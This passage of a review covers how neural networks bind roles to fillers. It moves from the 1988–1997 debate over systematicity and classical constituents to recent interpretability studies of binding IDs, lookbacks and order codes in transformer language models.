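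A classifier's success also doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. The link to the amygdala suggests that it does, and Frankland and Greene cite a 2007 study by Wu and colleagues in which damage to this temporal region impaired people's ability to assign roles. Other areas may still be able to assign them. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that language areas respond to the meaning of events in pictures as well as in sentences, but that understanding pictured events doesn't depend on them.

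The fMRI signal's slowness matters most for theories of binding by timing. In the 2015 experiment, Frankland and Greene averaged the scans over 7.5 seconds after each sentence. A scanner would miss both SHRUTI's slots, which last a few milliseconds, and a slower alternation of the kind LISA uses. If the same neurons represented the dog as agent, then the cat as patient, then the dog again, the average over several seconds would look like the sum of two overlapping patterns, which is what Lalisse and Smolensky's model assumes.

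Electrodes on the surface of the brain can record activity quickly enough to follow individual words. *Decoding words during sentence production* describes such recordings from people saying sentences like "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula". In the part of the cortex that controls speech movements, activity for the nouns appeared in the order people said them, even in passive sentences, so it reflected word order rather than who did what to whom.

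## Whether these codes have real constituents

If the brain's agent and patient codes overlap, as Lalisse and Smolensky concluded, then the activity for "the dog chased the man" is a sum of two patterns, and perhaps no group of neurons holds only the pattern for "dog". Tensor products with overlapping roles and Plate's convolutions have the same property. Smolensky had offered tensor products as an answer to the 1988 paper. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that such sums don't really have parts and so can't explain systematicity.

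### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated systematicity by contrasting native speakers with someone who learns English by memorizing a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals rarely have them either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse.

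Their argument from these facts to constituents has five steps:

1. The ability to think that John loves the girl and the ability to think that the girl loves John go together as a matter of law, so their pairing is not a coincidence.
2. To think a thought is to have a mental representation with that content. Connectionists generally agreed.
3. If the representations of the two thoughts consist of the same parts in the same kind of arrangement, a mind that can form one can form the other.
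4. If each representation is an unstructured whole, the ability to form one gives no reason to expect the other, just as understanding "rabbit" gives no reason to expect that someone understands "tree".
5. Nobody has offered another explanation, so mental representations have parts.

Similar reasoning applies to inference. Someone who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R", which suggests that mental processes respond to the form of a representation.

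Fodor and Pylyshyn chose this argument over an older one based on people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. A connectionist could deny that any human ability is unlimited, but they thought nobody could plausibly deny step 1. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, doubt that human thought is fully systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed for exceptions such as idioms, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help with "the man kicked the bucket". But the example of John and the girl needs only modest systematicity, which few people would deny.

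In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes a dilemma for connectionists. If their theory can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (a system of sentence-like mental representations), it is no alternative to the classical theory. A connectionist can escape only by explaining systematicity without implementing a language of thought. Tensor products seemed to offer a way to do this, because they reuse the same vectors without producing a string of symbols.

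### Parts that are missing from the whole

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin replied with a strict definition. One expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". An expression is tokened when a particular instance of it occurs, such as when someone writes it on a page. The word "Mary" meets this condition for "John loves Mary", since nobody can write the sentence without writing the word.

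Tensor products fail this test. In the earlier example, JOHN is (1, 2), MARY is (3, 1), and the overlapping role vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The code for "John loves Mary" is a table with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). These four numbers are the activations of the network's binding units, and neither John's numbers nor Mary's appear among them.

For Fodor and McLaughlin, whether a code has real constituents matters because only things that are present can be causes. Writing "P and Q" on a tape puts a "P" there for a machine to detect. If the constituents of a summed vector aren't there, they argued, it would be "a miracle" if the vector's effects depended on them. They concluded that a tensor product may represent a constituent structure without having one.

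In simple cases, a later unit can respond to the agent alone, although no group of units ever holds the agent's vector. Suppose the unit uses the dual of AGENT, (1, −0.75), as its weights on each row of the table. It receives 2.8 − 1.8 + 2.6 − 0.6 = 3, which is the sum of the two numbers in John's vector, (1, 2), and it would receive 3 whoever the patient was. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the four activations cause the response, and that "JOHN" is only an outsider's description of them. Smolensky eventually took a similar view.

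They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The same four numbers encode an agent (2.8, 2.6) and a patient (2.4, 0.8) if the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but nothing in the table shows whether that reading is correct. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996) answers that strings of letters have the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" could break into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical system avoids this only because its designer made it treat spaces as boundaries. A tensor product network likewise recovers the right fillers because its connections match particular role vectors. This is a good answer, but it implies that a code has parts only relative to the machinery that reads it, so examining a network's activations alone cannot settle whether it has constituents.

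### Smolensky's two levels

Smolensky describes a mental state as a pattern of activity over units at a lower level and as a symbolic structure, a set of fillers in roles, at a higher level. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said much the same about a network that implements a classical system, so the disagreement is about how the levels relate.

On an ordinary computer, someone who has the text of a Pascal program can predict everything it will do without knowing the machine code underneath, as long as the hardware works properly. In his 1991 reply, as Guarini explains it, Smolensky argues that networks with distributed codes are different. Their behavior can be described completely and precisely only at the level of individual units, and a description in terms of representations is approximate. Guarini calls this a split-level architecture. The split would remain even if every neuron worked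 perfectly.

In the example, the first number in the table, 2.8, is the sum of 1 from John and 1.8 from Mary. If the unit that reads it responds only to totals above 2, neither contribution is enough alone, but together they are. Separate rules for John as agent and Mary as patient then can't predict the unit's behavior. If the unit instead passes on a weighted sum, the contributions stay separate, and a description in terms of fillers and roles is exact. How well such a description fits a network therefore depends on what the later units compute.

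By 1995 Smolensky held that constituents help explain a network's behavior even though its algorithm doesn't operate on them. McLaughlin (1997) had space to answer only part of Smolensky's 1995 paper in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (ICS stands for "integrated connectionist/symbolic"). Fodor and McLaughlin had already pointed out that a more precise lower level doesn't discredit a higher one, since chemistry remains a legitimate science even if quantum mechanics is more exact. Guarini accepts this, but replies that classical theory makes the stronger claim that the level of representations is complete. If its account of that level is only approximate, classical theory is false, although people can still have thoughts with content.

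Chater and Oaksford agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that it is "mere implementation", because the hardware limits which mental processes are possible. A person could in principle add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first. Adding a million and a million this way would take a million steps. Most people can do the sum in under a second, and neurons are so slow that a process that short probably has only about a hundred steps in sequence. Even if the true limit is 10 or 100 times higher, the method is still impossible. Psychologists could therefore learn something important from a theory of how networks represent propositions, even if the representations were entirely classical.

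### Compositional without concatenation

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, questioned whether the whole has to contain its parts. In a concatenative scheme, it does. Written English and the usual notation of logic work this way. The alternative already described, in which the whole lacks the parts but a reliable process can recover them, is functionally compositional.

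His example is the logician Kurt Gödel's numbering system. If "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵, or 1,944. The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5. But every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 2 and 3 divide into 1,944. The system can express everything that the ordinary notation can.

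This distinction, which van Gelder developed further in a better-known 1990 paper, allows a position that Fodor and Pylyshyn hadn't considered in 1988. They had assumed that a representation without classical constituents is unstructured, so mental processes could respond only to past associations. But codes of van Gelder's second kind do have internal structure. In a trained network, sentences with the same grammatical form tend to get neighboring vectors, and later processes can respond to that similarity. As he put it, "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He admitted that connectionists had hardly begun to design processes that use such codes, and thought the best classical argument was that the attempt would fail for anything as complex as human thought.

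In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede accepted van Gelder's distinction but rejected his conclusion that such networks are not classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical architecture by two conditions, structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure, and neither condition mentions concatenation. Aydede compares this with sentence logic, which is the same formal system in any notation that keeps distinct sentences distinct and makes their parts recoverable, as Gödel numbering does. If connectionists can satisfy the two conditions without concatenation, Aydede argues, they have discovered a new and possibly exciting kind of language of thought.

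On this view, Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a constituent adds a requirement that the original hypothesis didn't have. But the view also makes the dilemma nearly impossible to escape, because any network that explains systematicity through structure counts as having a language of thought. More recently, Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* argues from evidence about the nervous system that the classical version of the hypothesis is false and that a nonclassical version has the best support. Much of the disagreement between van Gelder and Aydede is therefore about what to call the same network. Whether processes can respond to structure when the parts are absent is a separate, empirical question.

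### A network that turns actives into passives

In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers tested this in a small experiment, which he outlines in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He used a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network that Jordan Pollack had invented. The network compresses three patterns of 13 numbers into a single pattern of 13, then tries to reproduce the original three from it. Because the compressed pattern is the same size as each input, the network can use it as an input again, and so build up a phrase or sentence step by step.

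Chalmers combined five subjects, five verbs and five objects into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Passives have an extra layer of structure, so the network first compressed "is loved" and "by John" into 13 numbers each, then compressed those two patterns together with "Michael". After training, it could encode and decode all 250 sentences.

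He then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. Its input, middle and output layers had 13 units each. He trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the first network to decode each output. All 50 came out as the correct passive. Going from passive to active worked equally well.

If the network had only memorized 75 unrelated pairs, it could not have chosen the right passive out of 125 for a new sentence, so it must have learned something about the form of the codes. Chalmers emphasizes that the process never recovers "John", "loves" and "Michael" and then rearranges them, as a classical program would. Fodor and McLaughlin had ruled out the possibility of transforming the codes in this way.

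Chalmers trained the compressing network on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences, so only their transformation was new. Training on the transformation used 75 of the 125 sentences, so each word would almost certainly have appeared many times in each slot, and the test included no new names and no familiar names in new roles. Chalmers acknowledged that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form passives, and he didn't intend the experiment as a model of learning. The perfect score also doesn't show what happens in the middle layer, which might compute something like the separate words in a compressed form. Aydede found the result impressive but thought it too early to say whether structure-sensitive processing is possible without explicit parts.

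### Does the 1988 argument prove too much?

Chalmers (1990) also attacked the logic of the original argument in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, with an objection he calls "the simplest refutation". Fodor and Pylyshyn show that networks with one unit per concept can't combine meanings properly, then say that using patterns instead of single units makes no difference. Every network uses either single units or patterns, so the argument seems to show that no network can combine meanings. But Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network can implement a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can combine meanings. The argument contains no step that exempts such networks, so something in it must be wrong.

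Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she answers that everyone already knew about it, and that she has still proved there is no life anywhere else.

A defender can answer that the argument is about systems without classical constituents, not networks as such. On this reading, no such system can combine meanings, and any system with classical constituents is a classical system. The argument then doesn't apply to networks that implement Turing machines, because they have classical constituents. Chalmers had heard this answer and thought it begged the question, because the 1988 paper gives little support for the claim that only systems with classical constituents can combine meanings. This reading would also make the paper's long discussion of particular kinds of network pointless.

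The answer does seem to save Fodor and Pylyshyn from contradiction, especially since they state plainly that implementations are an exception. Lormand also thinks the argument can survive Chalmers's objection, although he believes the argument fails for a different reason. But the argument now depends entirely on the claim that only classical constituents can support systematic thought, a claim that van Gelder's distinction and Chalmers's experiment put in doubt.

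Chalmers's explanation of where the argument goes wrong is more useful than the refutation. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that a pattern over many units can be just as atomic as a single unit, but to rule out all distributed codes, they needed to show that it must be. Like Lormand, Chalmers finds that they assume a fixed place for each concept. When a network runs a Turing machine, the same symbol appears on different squares of the tape at different times, so different units represent it. Smolensky's tensor products and Pollack's compressed codes also let the representation of John change with his role. Chalmers notes that this flexibility makes it possible to represent structure, but that a network still needs the right design to do so.

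### Possible or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin had a reply to experiments like Chalmers's. They accepted that someone could build a systematic network, but objected that connectionism doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. In their notation, aRb is any relation between two things, such as John's loving Mary, and bRa is the reverse. They said Smolensky could wire a network that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but could equally well wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent "The Last of the Mohicans". They claimed that classical theory doesn't leave this choice open.

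Guarini thinks this treats "connectionism" as if it were a single design. A theory that allows any network guarantees nothing, but tensor products are a particular architecture. A network that has vectors for John, loving, Mary and each role, and that represents propositions by multiplying and adding them, can represent Mary's loving John if it can represent John's loving Mary. A designer would have to add something to prevent it. This reply works for the ability to represent propositions but not for inference, because a code for "Mary loves John" doesn't ensure that the rest of the network will make the right inferences from it.

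Chalmers replies that Fodor and McLaughlin ask about the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He argues that the test should be whether a mind would still become systematic if it developed under different conditions. A complete theory would need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. He concedes that connectionists had offered such a property but not the explanation.

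The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued since the late 1990s that classical theories don't guarantee systematicity either. Consider a mental grammar in which a sentence consists of an agent noun, a verb and a patient noun, where "John" is the only agent noun and "the girl" the only patient noun. This grammar has constituents, and its rules are sensitive to them, but it can form "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn get the right result because they assume a single category of noun phrase that can appear in both positions. They cite evidence that children never treat noun phrases in the two positions differently, but this is a fact about people that doesn't follow from having constituents. English pronouns show that grammars can make such distinctions, since "he" can be a subject but not an object.

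Hadley similarly concludes that neither classical nor connectionist designs make systematicity necessary in the strict sense that Fodor and McLaughlin demand. Both kinds of theory have to add that every role can take the same fillers. A classical theorist writes this into the grammar, and Smolensky builds it into the tensor product network by feeding every role from the same filler units. The agent noun and the patient noun in the odd grammar are, in effect, role-specific symbols, so a classical system can also have the problem of reduplicated concepts.

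The debate changed few minds. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without classical methods.

### Three checks for any network

A researcher can ask three testable questions about a particular network, classical or not, without using the words "constituent" or "implementation".

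One test of whether a code has real constituents is whether its parts can be recovered. A general procedure should take the network's code and a role and return the filler. It should work for combinations that weren't used to design or train it, because otherwise a long enough list of codes and their meanings would pass. It should also be simple, because a powerful enough decoder could do the binding itself. McCoy (2025) proposes a version of this check for trained networks. In one task, a network reads "16 5 40" and writes "forty five sixteen", which requires keeping track of which numbers it has seen and where. He hypothesizes that the vector in the middle of such networks is implicitly a tensor product. If so, some set of filler and role vectors should reproduce it.

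Parts that can be recovered from a code may still have no influence on behavior, as with the findings of a linear probe. The second check therefore changes the code, as activation patching does, to test whether the parts cause behavior. In the example, a researcher can subtract JOHN ⊗ AGENT from the table and add BILL ⊗ AGENT, where BILL is (0, 1). The rows become (1.8, 2.4) and (1.6, 0.8), and the network should now recover Bill as the agent, with Mary still the patient. If the network then answers every question as if Bill loved Mary, the agent component has the effects that Fodor and McLaughlin thought impossible for a part that isn't there. If the answers don't change, the network doesn't use that component. If they change in some other way, the chosen vectors are not the ones the network uses.

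The remaining check is whether the design makes systematicity more than an accident. One systematic network shows only that such networks are possible, which Fodor and McLaughlin never denied. A stronger test would train many networks of the same design from different random starting points and on different samples of sentences, leaving out some combinations, such as every sentence in which John is a patient. If nearly all the networks can still handle John as a patient, the design or the way it learns produces systematicity. If only some can, the result depends on luck, as Fodor and McLaughlin said it would. Removing one feature at a time, such as the shared filler units, would then show which is responsible.

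## How transformers find what goes with what

A transformer has a vector for each token and uses attention to copy information between tokens. It has no mechanism designed specifically for binding, so any binding it does is learned in training. If a trained model can answer that John loves Mary and not Sally, attention must at some point have combined information from the two names.

### The attention formula

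An attention head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's residual stream by each of them gives three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how much the head takes from each token, and the values are what it takes. The output for token *i* is

**o**<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> **v**<sub>j</sub>, where α<sub>ij</sub> = exp(**q**<sub>i</sub> · **k**<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(**q**<sub>i</sub> · **k**<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

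Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and *j* and *m* run over token *i* and all the tokens before it. The fraction, called softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Attention only reaches backward, so the vector for "Ann" can't contain anything about the "pie" that follows it. But a head can copy information about Ann into the vector for "pie", and the same head can copy information about Pete into the vector for "jam". A head at the end of the question then has to find the earlier "pie" and retrieve the information about Ann stored there.

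Suppose the key at "jam" is (2, 0, 0, 0), the key at the first "pie" is (0, 2, 0, 0), and the query at the end of the question is (0, 4, 0, 0). The score for "jam" is 0, and the score for "pie" is 8 divided by √4, which is 4. If the other tokens score low enough to ignore, softmax gives "jam" a weight of 0.018 and "pie" a weight of 0.982. Suppose also that each food's value holds what its vector contains about the person, which is (1, 2) for Pete and (3, 1) for Ann. The output is 0.018 × (1, 2) + 0.982 × (3, 1) = (2.96, 1.02), which is almost exactly the value for Ann.

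An attention head's lookup is close to retrieval from a tensor product. If the head skipped softmax and used the raw scores as weights, its output would be the sum of (**q** · **k**<sub>j</sub>) **v**<sub>j</sub>. Smolensky's network produces the same vector by binding each value to its key, adding the tables and multiplying the total by the query. With the overlapping role vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this returned John plus 0.6 of Mary. Softmax shrinks the error. A query of (10, 0) gives scores of 10 and 6, which softmax turns into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, ignoring the division by √*d*. But softmax needs the two scores separately, and a network that has already added its tables can no longer compute them.

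### One vector per token

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to add the tables together. In "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally", a head can copy information about John into the vector for "Mary" and information about Bill into the vector for "Sally". In "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", the same head would copy information about John into the vector for "Sally" and information about Bill into the vector for "Mary". The two sentences therefore produce different sets of vectors even though they contain the same words.

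A transformer applies the same weights to every token, instead of using a separate copy of its units for each proposition, so whatever it has learned about loving applies in the first clause and in the hundredth. As the text gets longer, only the number of vectors grows.

Crosstalk can return when a head combines information from several tokens into one vector. Suppose the values at the four names are the role–filler tables from the earlier example, and a head at the last token gives each name a weight of one quarter. Its output is a quarter of the table with columns (1, 3) and (5, 3), and the other pairing of couples produces the same output. A head avoids this if it puts nearly all its weight on one name, but then its query must pick out the right name. A model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so all the information it needs for an answer must eventually reach that vector.

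Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets the whole transformer architecture in terms of the 1990s vector models. Queries and keys act as roles, values are the fillers, attention retrieves a filler by its role, and the residual stream is a sum of bindings. Bindings interfere with one another unless the keys are nearly at right angles and each head attends to few tokens. The paper is a theoretical synthesis without measurements, and it leaves open what the keys in a trained model match on. In the pie example, they could match on the word "pie", the role of thing loved, or the second clause.

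### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) offered an early answer in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and asked which city Bob lives in. They hypothesized that the model marks each pair with an abstract tag, called a binding ID, so that Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose tag matches his.

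Most of their tests used LLaMA 30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. In one, they ran the model on a second passage about different people and countries, saved the vectors at its first country, and pasted them over the vectors for "France". The model then answered questions about Alice as if she lived in the new country's capital, and its answers about Bob didn't change. So the vectors at a country's token carry both the country and the tag, and the tag from one passage works in another.

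The next test changed the position signals so that the model processed the two names as if they had traded places. The model's answers hardly changed, although they should have reversed if it paired names with countries by their places in the text.

Third, Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the tag is simply a vector added to the vector for the name or country. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the two questions fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model was reliably giving Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. When they swapped both, the two changes cancelled and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length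 had no effect.

Addition can bind tags to people here because Alice and Bob have separate vectors. It couldn't do so in a single summed vector, because ALICE + FIRST + BOB + SECOND is the same sum whichever person has which tag. The tags serve the same purpose as the index vectors that Smolensky's network needed to hold two propositions at once, but they don't multiply the number of units.

The tags also partly transfer between tasks. With three pairs in the passage, the task's own tag differences gave 88% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Differences from a task about fruits gave 80%, from one about colored shapes 71%, and from short biographies only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and it became more reliable with size. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used another method. *What drives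 the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies how training produces such mechanisms and includes a similar subtract-and-add test on new names, estimating the tags on half of the entities and testing on the rest.

### Order codes and lookbacks

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that binding IDs largely follow the order in which things are mentioned, rather than being arbitrary labels. Their texts listed seven boxes with one object each, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction in the vectors for box names tracked each box's position in the list. When Dai and colleagues moved the vector for "Z" one step along this direction, the model completed the sentence with "stone", and after two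 steps with "map".

The steps were not perfectly even. In that list, six successive steps produced the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat, skipping the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. This makes the order code closer to a continuous scale with imprecise positions than to a row of separate slots.

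*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses such codes. In its stories, two characters fill different containers with different drinks, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The central operation is a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside content the model will need later, and the other, the pointer, sits at the token where it will need that content. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the content, called the payload.

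The model answers the question with two lookbacks. It gives every character, container and drink an order code and copies the codes for each drink's character and container into the vector of the drink's token. At the end of the question, the codes for the character and container being asked about serve as pointers to the drink whose vector contains the same codes. This first lookback retrieves the drink's order code, such as "second drink", which the second lookback uses as a pointer to retrieve the word.

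Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the intermediate step by copying a vector between two runs of Llama 3 70B. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The other story has the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, and its correct answer is tea, the first drink. They replaced the last token's vector in the original run with the one from the other run. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the correct answer to neither story. The vector at that depth was a pointer meaning "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, the same swap produced the other story's answer, "tea", in all 80 cases, because by then the word had replaced the pointer.

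Prakash and colleagues used only stories with two characters and two containers, and only those whose questions the models had answered correctly. They suggest that the roundabout method makes sense for a system that reads from left to right. The model processes the story before the question appears, so it stores addresses beside the information that might matter.

Models that take images as input show a similar sequence. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three colored squares in a row. When they replaced the last token's vector at layers 20 to 22 with the one from another image, one model named the color of the square in the corresponding place in the original image. When they did this at later layers, it named the color from the other image. Most of the information about the squares' order came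 from the part of the model that processes the picture, not from its language layers.

### Three ways to retrieve

Experiments with two or three pairs suggested that models find an item's partner by the pair's place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer lists. They ran two tasks, one about boxes and one about music, on nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They ran all ten of their tasks on two of the smaller models.

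They compared three mechanisms. A positional mechanism stores the number of the clause that the question is about and retrieves the item from that clause. A lexical mechanism stores the word in the question and retrieves whatever the text pairs with it. A reflexive mechanism stores a direct pointer to the answer itself. On an ordinary question all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts that pull them apart:

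- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Researchers ran the model on the counterfactual input, saved the last token's vector just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the run on the original input. The model's answer in that run depends on the information in the inserted vector.

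| What the pasted vector carries | Where it leads in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim loves tea | tea |

With 20 groups of three items each, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one indicated by position. Position still carried information there, but too imprecisely to identify a single group.

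The model made up the difference with one of the other two mechanisms, depending on where the answer stood within its group. It mainly used the lexical one when the answer came last, as in "What does Ann love?", and it used the reflexive one when the answer came first, as in "Who loves pie?" The reason is that a token can't attend to later tokens. "Ann" comes before "pie", so its vector contains no information about "pie", and a search for a token marked "pie" can't find it. The model first has to get a pointer to Ann from later in the clause.

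Pasting a pointer to "pie" would give the same result as pasting the word "pie" itself, so the reflexive mechanism needed a further check. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. When they pasted the vector at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the vector held a pointer, which would have had nothing to point to. When they pasted the vector one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then the vector held the word itself.

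They combined the mechanisms in one formula for the score of each group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*<sub>pos</sub> × (bell curve centered on the positional group) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> (if *i* is the lexical group) + *w*<sub>ref</sub> (if *i* is the reflexive group)

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The formula's weights were fitted to part of the data from Gemma 2 2B, and its predicted probabilities were then compared with the model's on held-out cases, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The formula averaged 0.95. The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract refers to this similarity, not to the share of answers the formula gets right. The earlier account, which uses position alone as a single sharp spike, scored 0.44. That is worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely, which scored about 0.5, so the earlier account does worse than a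 uniform guess on long lists. Removing the positional term from the full formula lowered its score to about 0.67.

The mix of mechanisms also changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. As the text grew toward 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became less precise for everything in the first half except the first group. They think this may explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long documents.

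Later work supports this division between position and content and suggests that it is not fixed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates separate subspaces for order and word identity within the queries and keys. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model retrieved by position when trained only on text, while a version also trained on images matched content directly.

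### Which fact, and which place in it

A fact's position in a list identifies the fact but not who plays which role in it. "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" can each be the first fact in a text, so a code for "first fact" does not distinguish them.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, shows that the order codes number propositions rather than names, much as the index vectors in a product code would. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the model's state after a question about Carol with the average states for each place in the order. The state was closer to the average for "second fact" than to the average for "third name" in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B and 96% in a Gemma and a Llama model.

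The code for "second fact" also carries over to new texts. Zhou averaged the change in a model's state when a question switches from the first fact to the second, then added this average to the model's state on questions about new lists of four facts. Such vectors led Qwen to the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of equal length succeeded at most 0.01% of the time. The vector contained nothing about names or foods, so it could be applied to any list.

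For two-place facts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David", Zhou found that the states are organized by fact and by argument slot, meaning which of the two people the question asks for. Fact and slot together accounted for 65% to 82% of the variation in held-out data, depending on the model. These are the two labels a system needs to pass the role-reversal test with two propositions. But the lover always comes first in sentences like these, so the slot could encode either a person's role or the order in which the people are named.

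Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person has several relations. One text includes "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". They number the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them, so Phoenix belongs to person 1 and relation 1, Perm to person 1 and relation 2, Austin to person 2 and relation 1, and Berlin to person 2 and relation 2.

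In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear method could recover both numbers from the city token's vector using a handful of dimensions. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors form a grid with people along one direction and relations along the other, and each person-relation pair has its own cell.

To check that the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues prompted them with an analogy, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", whose answer, Berlin, depended on both numbers. They moved the stored vector for "Berlin" around the plane and measured how strongly the model favored "Berlin" as an answer. This preference was strongest inside Berlin's own cell and weakened as the vector moved away. Pushing the vectors along the grid's directions also made the answers increasingly inaccurate, while similar pushes along random directions had little or no effect. When the researchers changed only the relation number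 in the example, for instance from 1 to 2, the model's preference moved toward the answer that fits the new number.

In "John loves Mary and hates Sally", a pool of unstructured features doesn't specify whether John loves Mary or hates her. A grid of this kind does, because Mary is in the cell for John and the first relation, and Sally is in the cell for John and the second. If Bill also loves one person and hates another, they get their own cells. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected features like "the one John loves" to multiply without limit. Here the model builds that feature from two coordinates, so further people or relations take new positions along the same two directions and don't require new units.

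The grid is still not a set of roles. Its second coordinate means something like "the second relation in this text", so the same cell could hold a beloved in one text and a birthplace in another. A rule such as "people who love someone are jealous of rivals" has to apply to lovers wherever they appear, and the cell alone can't identify them. However, some evidence suggests that the coordinate is more than a count. "Hails from" and "was born in" share a relation number. The method still recovered the numbers fairly well when Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts about later people, and relations with similar meanings had similar positions.

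The other gap is that in all these texts, the thing in the cell comes after the person it belongs to. "Mary is loved by John" would presumably put John in one of Mary's cells, although John is the agent. In "John loves Mary, and Mary loves George", Mary is first something in John's cell and then a person with cells of her own, and inferring that John is jealous of George requires connecting the two. Dai and colleagues say they did not study such shifts. Probes trained on agents and patients address the separate question of whether models also have a code for agents in general, whatever the order and the verb.

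### When the facts change

A system must also be able to undo a binding. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) warns that good recall of fixed facts doesn't establish that a model keeps track of a changing world. Four other studies from 2026 gave models facts that change. Two of them looked for a point where the model rewrites its whole record of the situation after an update, and neither found one.

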